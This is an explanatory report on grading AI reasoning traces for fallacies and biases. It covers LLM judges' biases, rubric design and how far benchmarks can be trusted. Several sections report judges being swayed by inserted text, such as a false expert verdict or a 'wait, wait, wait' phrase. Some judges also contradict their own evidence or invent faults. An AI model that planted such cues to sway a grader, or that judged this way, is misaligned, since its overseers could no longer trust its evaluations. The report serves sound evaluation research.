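A grader that does well on textbook fallacies can do badly on real traces because real errors are much rarer. Singh's retrained classifier caught about 143 of the 150 fallacies in the Reddit test and wrongly flagged 40 of the 150 sound arguments. If it kept the same sensitivity and specificity on 1,000 traces, the results would depend heavily on how many contained a fallacy:

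| Traces with a fallacy | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 477 | 133 | 78% |
| 100 | 95 | 240 | 28% |
| 20 | 19 | 261 | 7% |

When a grader checks each step separately, longer traces are more likely to receive a false flag. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent. A sound trace of 60 steps has a 45% chance of receiving at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). To bring that chance below 10%, the grader would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one sound step in 570. Few tests on short examples are large enough to measure an error rate that low.

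Fallacies are also easier to detect in textbook examples. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for 11 types of fallacy and used them to generate 20 examples of each. Depending on the model, the right label appeared for an average of 57% to 87% of the generated examples, but only 37% to 52% of the Reddit posts. The Reddit averages are rough because some types had only a few posts, but every model did better on the generated examples. A quiz question contains the whole argument in a sentence or two, whereas in a trace the evidence for a conclusion may be dozens of steps back, and the model may later withdraw the conclusion.

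Ramineni and colleagues saw a similar drop between models. They asked a judge whether a trace was likely to lead to a biased answer. On 87 Qwen3 traces, deliberately sampled to include many wrong answers, the judge's verdicts correlated with biased answers at 0.73. On the full set of questions with GPT-OSS-120B, the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.41 depending on the settings. That was still better than the older methods they compared it with, which reached at most 0.19. GPT-OSS wrote much shorter traces and did not overthink, so the most useful warning sign was missing.

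Finding the faulty step is harder than deciding whether a trace contains one. If a model writes "always late" in its second step and adds a week because of it in its ninth, the ninth step is a sensible inference from a bad premise. A grader that compares each step with the ones before it should flag only the second step, while a grader that checks whether each step is justified overall may flag both. The two graders then report different counts for the same mistake. Someone correcting the reasoning needs to know that the error began in the second step, because changing only the ninth would leave the bad premise for later steps to use.

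The safest way to measure a grader's performance on a set of traces is to have people label some of them, including traces the grader did not flag. If 2% of traces contain a fallacy, a random sample of 100 will have about two, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. *BiasTrace* dealt with a similar shortage by drawing about 80% of its sample from traces with wrong answers. This gives people more errors to check, but the sample's error rate then differs from the full set's, so an evaluator must adjust for the difference before predicting how many of the grader's flags will be right.

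## What biases do automated graders bring to the task?

Running an LLM judge several times on the same trace and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors, but not errors the judge makes nearly every time. A judge with belief bias, for example, may repeatedly accept the invalid argument that roses are flowers because both need water, and the agreement between runs will look like reliability. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) cites studies that found this bias in language models, so a judge that looks for it in another model's reasoning may have it too.

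### Changing what shouldn't matter

Researchers usually look for a judge's biases with paired-prompt tests, for example by reversing the order of two answers and checking whether the verdict changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated these tests with CALM, a framework that covers 12 biases. In most of its tests, a judge picks the better of two answers, then picks again after another model pads one of them, changes its tone or adds an invented citation. Other tests add a line to the judge's instructions, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers.

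The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after a prompt is altered. Judges also change their verdicts at random, so Ye and colleagues repeated the unaltered prompts for comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same verdict 91.5% of the time on unaltered prompts, but only 61.0% of the time when the prompt included a statement of majority opinion. That was the worst result of the six judges on this test, although Claude did best on five other tests.

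The bias that matters most for grading reasoning is fallacy oversight, which means ignoring bad logic when the final answer is right. The six judges kept their verdicts in 91.7% to 98.5% of these tests, but these rates are hard to interpret because a fallacy, unlike padding, makes an argument worse, so a good judge should sometimes change its verdict. In a separate test, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to name the bias in a judging prompt. They recognised fallacy oversight in only 52% and 46% of cases, compared with 100% and 92% for the pull of majority opinion.

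Five of the six judges also scored their own answers 4% to 9% higher than the other judges did, while the sixth, ChatGPT, scored its own 17% lower. Differences in strictness may explain some of these gaps, since a strict judge gives low scores to all answers, including its own.

Stronger judges are less biased, but not free of bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reversed the order of two answers and found that the tiny Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts, while the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%.

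Judges that reason at length can also be swayed by such influences. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller reasoning model with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. On one set of answer pairs, a false claim that most people preferred the worse answer cut R1's accuracy from 73% to 37%. The paper concludes that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority opinion, but its figures don't support this. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart, fell from 70% to 25% on the same pairs, and it dropped more than R1's on the other three sets of human preferences. GPT-4o lost the least. On factual questions, R1's accuracy changed by at most 10 percentage points.

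Wang and colleagues also inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers. This pushed the DeepSeek models towards the second answer, perhaps because the phrase made it seem more carefully considered. Such phrases are common in reasoning traces, so a judge that compares traces might reward the appearance of reflection, though the experiment didn't test that. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a thinking mode made judges more robust to every bias it tested. On balance, reasoning probably makes judges less biased, but it doesn't eliminate their biases.

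### Earlier scores as anchors

Many systems send work back for revision until a judge accepts it, and the judge may see the score from the previous round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether that score affects the next one. They took 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one version of the prompt, the judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also saw that the text was a revision, the attempt number, and an earlier score that the researchers had drawn at random from below 4.

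The texts were identical in both versions, so the scores should have been too:

| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in acceptance rate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
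| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For every judge but the last, scores fell by more than the choice of texts could easily explain. Each judge scored each version of each text, including a third version that mentioned only the revision, 100 times at each of four randomness settings, for 192,000 attempts in all. Averaging the repeats made the shift easier to measure but didn't remove it.

In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one creative text, earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect, each moving the first digit of its likely score from 5 to 4. This may not be anchoring in the usual sense, where a lower number has a stronger effect. The judge may have inferred that the text had failed before. That would be a fair inference if the earlier score were real, but it would still make the second score less valuable than an independent one.

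The same thing happened with labels. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 human-labelled items from a system that checks marketing messages for prohibited content. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it couldn't see the old label, and 11.3% when it could. The other 219 items had correct labels, so the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these items correctly without seeing a label, but it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.2%) after seeing it.

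### One false sentence

Some judges can run code, query databases and open files to check whether an AI agent has finished a task. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether this ability protects judges from confirmation bias. Each of four judges assessed about 980 attempts at tasks that included database changes, file sorting, web research and software repairs. The researchers knew from automatic checks which attempts had succeeded.

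Each judge assessed every task three times, and the majority decided its verdict. It then repeated the process with one added sentence, which claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Wherever the judge had been right, the sentence was false:

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy if it contradicts every correct verdict |
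| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% |

Opus went from being the most accurate judge without the sentence to the least accurate with it. The rate at which judges reversed correct verdicts varied by type of task, from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% (36 of 47) for Qwen on one set of database tasks. Sonnet had produced the software repairs itself, so a preference for its own work may partly explain its low rate.

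An expert's opinion deserves weight when a judge has nothing else to go on, but these judges often had better evidence. In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it failed the agent, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A panel of three models classified the overturned verdicts and attributed 75% of Opus's and 67% of Sonnet's to this kind of deference. The two open-weight judges more often invented a fault or stopped checking too soon. Even a remark from someone who admitted having "only skimmed" the work overturned 8% of correct verdicts, though some of those reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

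Brown and colleagues also ran a test closer to grading a trace for fallacies, in which Sonnet 4.6 read failed attempts at a task and marked each of seven or nine kinds of error as present or absent. When a note said that a domain expert had found every error on the list, Sonnet marked 80% of the errors it had otherwise left unmarked, compared with 38% when the note credited an earlier LLM judge. In another comparison, the effect was 65% when the note asserted the errors and 22% when it asked the judge to verify them. Asking a judge about specific fallacies is therefore safer if the wording doesn't imply they are present.

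### Condemning a sound judgement

A judge can also penalise correct reasoning. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a test that Banaji and two colleagues had given to people in 2019. In the test, a man and a woman work for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The models estimated how likely each was to be the pilot, then revised the estimate after learning that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. Both models initially rated the man as more likely to be the pilot, in line with the base rates, and their revisions came close to what Bayes' theorem requires.

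GPT-4o and Claude read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this judgement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on all four and Claude's was 1, while people's medians were 3 to 4. Claude gave a 1 for fairness and justice every time.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' other answers weaken the charge. In a separate experiment, both models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0% in at least 99% of trials. If no nurse performs surgery, anyone who does must be a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be one and Person X is wrong. In a pilot study, both models also answered "equally likely" every time when asked about the two surgeons directly, so they were criticizing an answer they would not have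 given themselves. Person X is right, however, if a few nurses perform surgery. Suppose 1% of nurses and 25% of doctors do, and the chance of being the doctor is 70% for the man and 30% for the woman beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, those chances rise to 98% and 91% after the surgery. Still, a disagreement this small hardly justifies the lowest rating for intelligence and fairness.

A judge with this tendency might mark a correct use of a base rate as a bias. For example, a trace might conclude that an unnamed American nurse is probably a woman because most American nurses are women. A rubric can include a separate item on whether it is fair to act on such an estimate. Evaluators can test their own judge by giving it matched arguments about people and light bulbs that use the same numbers. Their judge may not behave like GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

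### Removing, reordering and correcting

The surest remedy is to leave out of the prompt anything the judge doesn't need, such as earlier scores and the names of authors. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that source labels can sway the verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemini. Removing names doesn't remove style, however, and Ye and colleagues found that most judges favoured their own answers even when the answers were anonymous.

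Warnings are less dependable. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier evaluations, wrong labels on the marketing messages no longer lowered its overall accuracy. But its score for the one summary they tested still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning, and by 0.63 when they asked for step-by-step analysis. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a similar warning, which cut the share of correct verdicts that the false sentence overturned from 18% to 5%. It also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the sentence corrected from 30% to 12%.

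When a judge compares two traces, evaluators can run each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. Shuffling the order across many pairs takes less compute and cancels the effect of order in the average, though individual verdicts remain unreliable. Neither method helps when a judge grades one trace at a time.

Another approach trains a second model to detect the judge's biases. The detector in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, by Yang, Bao and colleagues, reads a verdict and writes an analysis of whether it is biased. If it finds a bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. A detector with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 18.5 percentage points across three biases.

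Most of that gain came from one artificial test, in which the right answer was a bare number and the wrong one had a long explanation. Accuracy there rose by 37.2 points, compared with 9.9 on the test for majority opinion and 8.5 on the test for emotional tone. On two outside benchmarks, the same detector added only 1 to 2 points, while a larger version added 5 to 11. Some judges kept a biased verdict even after the detector flagged it. The detector's training did not cover fallacies or the use of base rates.

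### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can help when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they always err on the same items, the majority vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Using different models therefore matters more than using many copies of one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model was the biggest source of disagreement between judges, and that groups of three different models reduced bias more than groups that could repeat a model. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a panel of smaller models from different families beat a single large judge at as little as a seventh of the cost.

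But different models still share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine judges on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent judges that such a panel is worth is

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. For this panel, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

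Judges from different developers can also share biases. Brown and colleagues' false sentence misled models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and both models that Vitali and Banaji tested condemned Person X. When most judges are wrong about a type of argument, voting increases the error rate. If each of three judges independently marks a sound base-rate argument as biased 70% of the time, a majority vote will do so 78% of the time.

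Comparing the panel's grades with human labels can reveal an error the judges share, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to use those labels to correct a judge's totals. But the labelers need to know the standard. In the 2019 study, 93% of participants thought the man and the woman who had performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and they too rated Person X as inaccurate and unfair.

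## How should a grading rubric be written?

Writing a rubric means settling in advance the questions graders disagree on, such as how many late projects justify the claim "always late". The writer must decide what the grader judges, which labels the grader can use and how to turn those labels into a score. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from essays, summaries and chatbot answers, so it may apply only partly to reasoning traces.

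### One overall score or separate criteria

A grader can give a trace a single score for its reasoning or answer a separate question about each kind of error. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that uses separate criteria by default, partly because evaluators can then measure the reliability of each one. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 invented chatbot conversations on six criteria. It matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time, but only 38% to 58% of the time for the four qualities rated on a scale, such as helpfulness. On response length, it recognised 70% of the overly short answers but only 14% of the overly long ones, a weakness that an overall score alone would not have revealed.

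Separate criteria are also meant to limit the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression of one quality spreads to the others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for this effect in essay scoring. After adjustment for each essay's quality with a statistical model, the LLM judges' scores for different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26. That figure depends heavily on the statistical model's calibration, since the same human raters had correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

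Splitting the rubric does little good if the judge still answers everything at once. Rao and Callison-Burch send the judge a separate request for each criterion, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does the same in its main runs to avoid halo effects. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested the difference on answers that had to follow detailed instructions. The table shows how closely each judge's ranking of the answers matched the human ranking, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation:

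| What the judge did | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave one overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Answered yes-or-no criteria, one per request | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Answered yes-or-no criteria, all in one request | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Judges that answered all the criteria together said "yes" far too often. The overall score did best, possibly because the team combined the criteria by taking the share of "yes" answers, which gives trivial and central requirements equal weight. On essays, separate criteria did better in some comparisons and an overall score did better in others. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models had more difficulty giving an overall score than judging factual criteria, while people had less.

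The main drawback of scoring criteria separately is that it takes more requests. Three judges grading 1,000 traces on five criteria need 15,000 requests, compared with 3,000 for an overall score. The extra requests are usually justified for fallacies and biases, because nobody can tell from an overall score of 6 out of 10 what went wrong. It still makes sense to collect overall scores on a sample, to check whether the criteria together capture what experts mean by good reasoning.

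### Yes-or-no labels and scales

Finer labels carry more information only if graders can tell them apart. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) altered the internal activity of Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, to stop it from repeating falsehoods in its prompts. Two people then labelled 25 of the new answers as corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, degraded or already correct. They agreed on 68%, with a kappa of 0.54. When the researchers merged the five labels into "corrected" and "not corrected", agreement rose to 84% and kappa to 0.68.

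Merging labels can never lower raw agreement, because it can only remove disagreements. Here the annotators disagreed on eight of the 25 answers, and merging removed four of those disagreements. With so few answers, the gain in kappa is also uncertain. Merging also hid the fact that the intervention had made three answers worse, which someone deciding whether to use it would want to know. The final labels put 11 answers in the "corrected" group and 14 in the other, which combined those three with 5 partial corrections and 6 unchanged answers.

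In an earlier round, one of the two annotators was a language model. Its kappa with the human was 0.76 on the two-level version, higher than the kappa between the two people, but only 0.42 on the five-level one. Across 50 judgements it used only three of the five labels and never chose "degraded", a failure that its good two-level agreement hid. Davide and Collovà replaced the model with a person, based their main result on the two-level version and reported the finer labels as description. This is a sensible policy for fallacies too, since evaluators who collect only coarse labels can't recover the detail later.

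If a quality comes in degrees, the number of points on the scale matters less than the quality being measured. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human and average model scores, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.85 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.84 on 0 to 100 and 0.81 on 0 to 10. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement ranged from 0.91 for the similarity of two sentences to 0.52 for open-ended chatbot answers. The experiment did not test yes-or-no scoring. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend yes-or-no criteria where there is a defensible threshold, and scales where the steps between levels are meaningful.

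### How the levels look to a judge

The presentation of a scale can change an LLM judge's scores even when its meaning stays the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judges the same answers to score from 1 to 5, and changed either the order of the level descriptions or the names of the levels. The table shows the rank correlation between each judge's scores and human scores on 2,780 answers:

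| Judge | Levels listed 1 to 5 | Listed 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters, E to A | Roman numerals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.564 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.531 | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.538 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Mistral Small | 0.506 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.510 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.524 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.480 |

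Listing the best level first helped all five judges here, but on another dataset with human scores it slightly hurt two of them. Roman numerals helped GPT-4o and hurt both Qwen models. The paper recommends deliberately departing from convention, for example by using descending order or letter grades. But most of the gains are small and depend on the model, so it is safer to try a few formats on labelled examples and then use the best one for every model being compared. Shuffling the options, which *Autorubric* does by default, doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. In single runs with three judges, turning shuffling off changed accuracy by −0.4, −4.3 and +4.6 percentage points.

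Li and colleagues found a larger effect when they added a reference answer and its score to the prompt. When the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen models tended to give the new answer a similar score. A reference answer with full marks produced the most accurate scores without pulling them towards its own. The equivalent in a rubric for reasoning would be a sound argument about the same question. The judge might then mark down a trace that reaches the answer by a different sound route, so the instructions should state that other sound routes are acceptable.

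### Steps, lists and weights

Grading every step shows where an error is but takes much more work. A 60-step trace with five criteria requires 300 verdicts, compared with five for the whole trace. Graders who judge each step in isolation also can't see whether the model later withdrew it. If graders judge only the whole trace, two of them can agree that it contains a hasty generalisation while having different sentences in mind. Asking for one verdict per criterion on the whole trace, with a quotation of the faulty step, avoids most of both problems. This doesn't give a full count of errors, so an evaluator who needs one must ask for every instance and decide whether a repeated claim counts again.

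With a fixed list of errors, all graders look for the same things and it is possible to measure their agreement on each error, but they will miss anything not on the list. Graders who describe faults in their own words can catch unexpected ones, but someone then has to decide whether "jumps to conclusions" and "sample too small" describe the same fault before calculating agreement. A short fixed list with an "other" field keeps most of the advantages of both. If graders repeatedly record the same fault under "other", it should probably become a separate criterion.

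The next choice is whether to count errors equally or weight them by their effect on the conclusion. For a rubric that only deducts points, the formula in *Autorubric* is

score = 1 − (weight of the errors found ÷ total weight of all the error criteria)

Suppose a rubric has one criterion for errors that the answer depends on, with a weight of 3, and one for errors elsewhere, with a weight of 1. A trace that fails only the first criterion scores 0.25, and a trace that fails only the second scores 0.75. With equal weights, both would score 0.5. The weighted scores are closer to what most readers care about, but the choice of 3 is subjective. If experts have already given overall marks, evaluators can estimate the weights from them. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with chemistry answers by finding the weights that best reproduced the teaching assistants' marks. Publishing the unweighted labels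 lets readers who disagree with the weights apply their own.

### "Cannot tell" and "more than one label"

A grader may lack the information to decide whether an argument is a fallacy, as with "No test found harm, so it is safe" when nothing shows how good the tests were. If the rubric offers only "fallacy" and "no fallacy", the grader has to guess, and readers of the results won't know that the label was a guess.

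*Autorubric* lets a grader answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the evaluator chooses how this affects the score. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted error criteria, and the grader finds one error and cannot tell about another. The trace scores 0.75 if the evaluator leaves out the undecided criterion (1 − 1/4), 0.80 if it counts as no error (1 − 1/5) and 0.60 if it counts as an error (1 − 2/5). Leaving it out is usually fairest, but a model might then benefit from writing vague traces. Evaluators should therefore report how often graders chose "cannot tell". Graders should also have to name the missing information, which discourages them from using the option to avoid hard cases.

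A grader who has all the information may still find two labels reasonable, for example because "always" might just mean "often". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) compares making raters choose one label with letting them select every label they consider reasonable. Suppose all the raters and the judge think both "fallacy" and "no fallacy" are reasonable labels for a step. If they have to choose one, and the raters choose "no fallacy" while the judge chooses "fallacy", their measured agreement is zero even though they hold the same view. Forced choices can therefore lead an evaluator to pick a worse judge. In a later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those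 selected using all the reasonable labels.

For a yes-or-no criterion, a "could be either" option lets graders record that both answers are defensible. It should be separate from "cannot tell", because more context may supply missing information but won't settle a difference in interpretation. When graders choose from a list of fallacies, they also need to distinguish alternative labels for one fault from labels for two faults in the same step, as MAFALDA does.

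### A rubric for the project estimate

The following short rubric covers hasty generalisation and anchoring. The grader reads the prompt and the whole trace first, then completes five fields for each suspected error:

1. Quote the step exactly.
2. State the inference as "from X, the model concludes Y", without adding premises.
3. Name the support that is missing.
4. Say whether a later step or the answer uses Y as a reason.
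5. Cross out the step and say whether the remaining argument still leads to the same conclusion.

A hasty generalisation is a claim about a whole class based on too few or unrepresentative cases. Hedged claims such as "this project may be late too" don't count. The possible labels are "present and relied on", "present but not relied on", "absent", "could be either" and "cannot tell".

Anchoring is a shift towards a number that should not affect the answer, so a grader who sees a single trace can choose only "suspected", "no sign in the text" or "cannot tell".

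In the software project example, the model takes a colleague's uninformed guess of 12 weeks and ends up at 13. A completed form might look like this:

| Field | Hasty generalisation | Anchoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted step | "The last two projects were late, so this firm's projects are always late" | "I'll start from 12 weeks" |
| Inference | From two late projects, the model concludes that all the firm's projects are late | From the colleague's guess, the model concludes that 12 weeks is a good starting point |
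| Missing support | The record of the firm's other projects | A reason to trust someone who has not seen the plans |
| Relied on? | Yes, as the reason why "the estimate should go up" | Yes, as the figure that the model then raises |
| Effect of removing it | No stated reason remains for going above 12 weeks | No stated basis remains for any particular number |
| Label | Present and relied on | Suspected |

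A more charitable grader might write in the second field that the firm's projects are *often* late, and then label the step "could be either". The form shows where the two graders disagree, which a label of "fallacy" or "no fallacy" alone would not. If the evaluator wants a single answer, the rubric can add a rule that graders read "always" literally unless the model softens it later.

The fifth field also needs a rule that the grader must cross out the step without repairing it. A careful estimator could also reach 13 by arguing that two recent delays justify adding a week, but that would replace the model's premise with a better one. The claim that the impatient client will cancel fits neither definition, so it belongs under "other", marked as not relied on because the model rejected it.

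The strongest anchoring label is "suspected" because crossing out a sentence doesn't show what the model would have answered without seeing the guess. A paired-prompt test can show whether the guess shifts the model's estimates on average, but the label on a single trace should still be "suspected". Even if the estimates average 20 weeks without the guess, an individual answer of 13 might have occurred anyway. "No sign in the text" is a weaker claim than "absent" because a trace can omit the number that influenced the answer.

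A program can check that the quoted words occur in the trace, which catches judges that invent evidence. The explanation also needs to match the label. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) found a mismatch when testing a criterion that medical answers meet only if they do *not* include follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed because it included such questions, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also wrongly marked it as met, but gave no explanation. Criteria avoid this problem if "yes" always means that an error is present.

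### Trying it out

Even a carefully worded rubric needs a pilot, because its writer already knows what it is supposed to mean and may miss ambiguities. At least two people label a small set of traces separately, then calculate their agreement on each criterion before discussing the labels. Agreement reached through discussion is weak evidence of how the rubric will work for someone who wasn't there.

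They then go through the disagreements and revise the definitions. The fix is often simple. In the Minerva study, annotators sometimes took the label "no regression" to mean that the answer had not got worse, so Davide and Collovà renamed it "already correct". They also wrote three rules for settling the remaining disagreements, but reported the agreement from before they applied those rules.

Examples from the pilot can go into the rubric. Huynh and colleagues raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on essay word choice from 0.44 to 0.55 by adding three scored examples and more context and asking about each criterion separately. Adding examples made little difference on the instruction-following task, where they came from different questions. In *Autorubric*, five examples raised a judge's accuracy on chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%, improving 54 verdicts and making 32 worse. An example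 of "always late" may help a judge recognise similar claims, or may lead it to miss generalisations without the word "always".

The graders should test the revised rubric on new traces, because they will remember what they decided about the old ones. Traces that answer the same question should all be used either for revising the rubric or for testing it. Han and Kim split news summaries this way, keeping all the summaries of an article together so that none of the test articles had influenced the revision.

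If a criterion is still unreliable after a revision or two, the evaluator can split it into simpler questions or drop it. Dropping it means the rubric covers fewer errors. Without "missing logic", for example, the *BiasTrace* labels no longer covered the errors closest to logical fallacies. Evaluators should list the criteria they dropped, so that readers don't assume the traces were free of those errors.

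### Agreement at the expense of meaning

A serious objection to this whole process is that tighter rules may increase agreement between graders by narrowing what the rubric measures. For example, a rule that a hasty generalisation must contain "always", "never" or "all" would produce almost perfect agreement, but it would miss "the last two projects were late, so this one will be", which is equally weak reasoning.

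Han and Kim provide evidence that rewriting a rubric can make LLM judges agree more with each other without bringing their grades closer to those of human experts. Five LLM judges applied existing rubrics, and Claude Opus 5.5, given the judges' explanations but no human labels, rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most. On news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, while rewriting an equal number of other clauses had almost no effect. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (a difference of −0.007 in rank correlation, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general chat, the rewriting produced no clear gain in either kind of agreement. This is probably because an editor given only the judges' disagreements can choose one reading of an unclear clause but can't tell which reading the experts had in mind.

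A vague rubric doesn't measure the broader idea either. If Anna flags a generalisation from fewer than five cases and Ben flags one only when he can think of a counterexample, their combined count has no clear meaning. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, then settling them with human labels or the original instructions. Evaluators can also ask experts to read a sample of traces without the rubric and mark any generalisation they consider unsupported. If the experts keep finding ones that the rubric misses, its definition is too narrow, however well the graders agree. Some narrowing may still be worth accepting if the score's name reflects it. For example, graders can apply the label "universal claims drawn from a few cases" more easily than "logical soundness", and readers will know what it covers.

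## Why do scores for freedom from bias differ?

A freedom-from-bias score is any number that summarizes how free a model's reasoning is from biases, fallacies or both. It depends on the model, but also on what the evaluator measured, which items the test included, which formula combined the results, who graded the traces and how long the traces were. Any of these other factors can change which of two models looks better.

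### What the score measures

Some evaluators count how often an irrelevant detail changes a model's answer, some count fallacies in its reasoning traces, and others test whether it can spot errors in someone else's argument. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. In Kraishan's paired-prompt tests, DeepSeek-R1's answers shifted by an average of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's (0.249), which doesn't reason at length. Yet R1 was the best of five models at noticing fallacies in the role-play benchmark ISFallacy.

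Tests with the same name may measure different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two benchmarks that measure the same quality should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning mostly agreed, but the correlations between benchmarks for social bias were often close to zero or negative.

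One popular social-bias benchmark, BBQ, seems to depend heavily on reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may reason poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). *CogBias* took its social questions from BBQ, so the models' scores on those questions may partly reflect their reasoning ability.

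The scoring format matters too. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (regression weights of 0.275 and 0.138). A paired-prompt test with multiple-choice answers might therefore rank models differently from an LLM judge for reasons unrelated to bias. Desai and colleagues warn that weak correlations don't prove a benchmark is bad, because "bias" may cover several qualities that don't necessarily occur together. Still, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found widespread gaps in the evidence that they measure what they are supposed to.

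### Which biases and items the test includes

Which model appears less biased can depend on which biases are tested. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, by Malberg and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0.00 for in-group bias (favouring one's own group) and 0.79 for survivorship bias (learning only from the cases that succeeded). GPT-4o mini scored 0.63 and 0.30, so it showed more in-group bias than GPT-4o but less survivorship bias.

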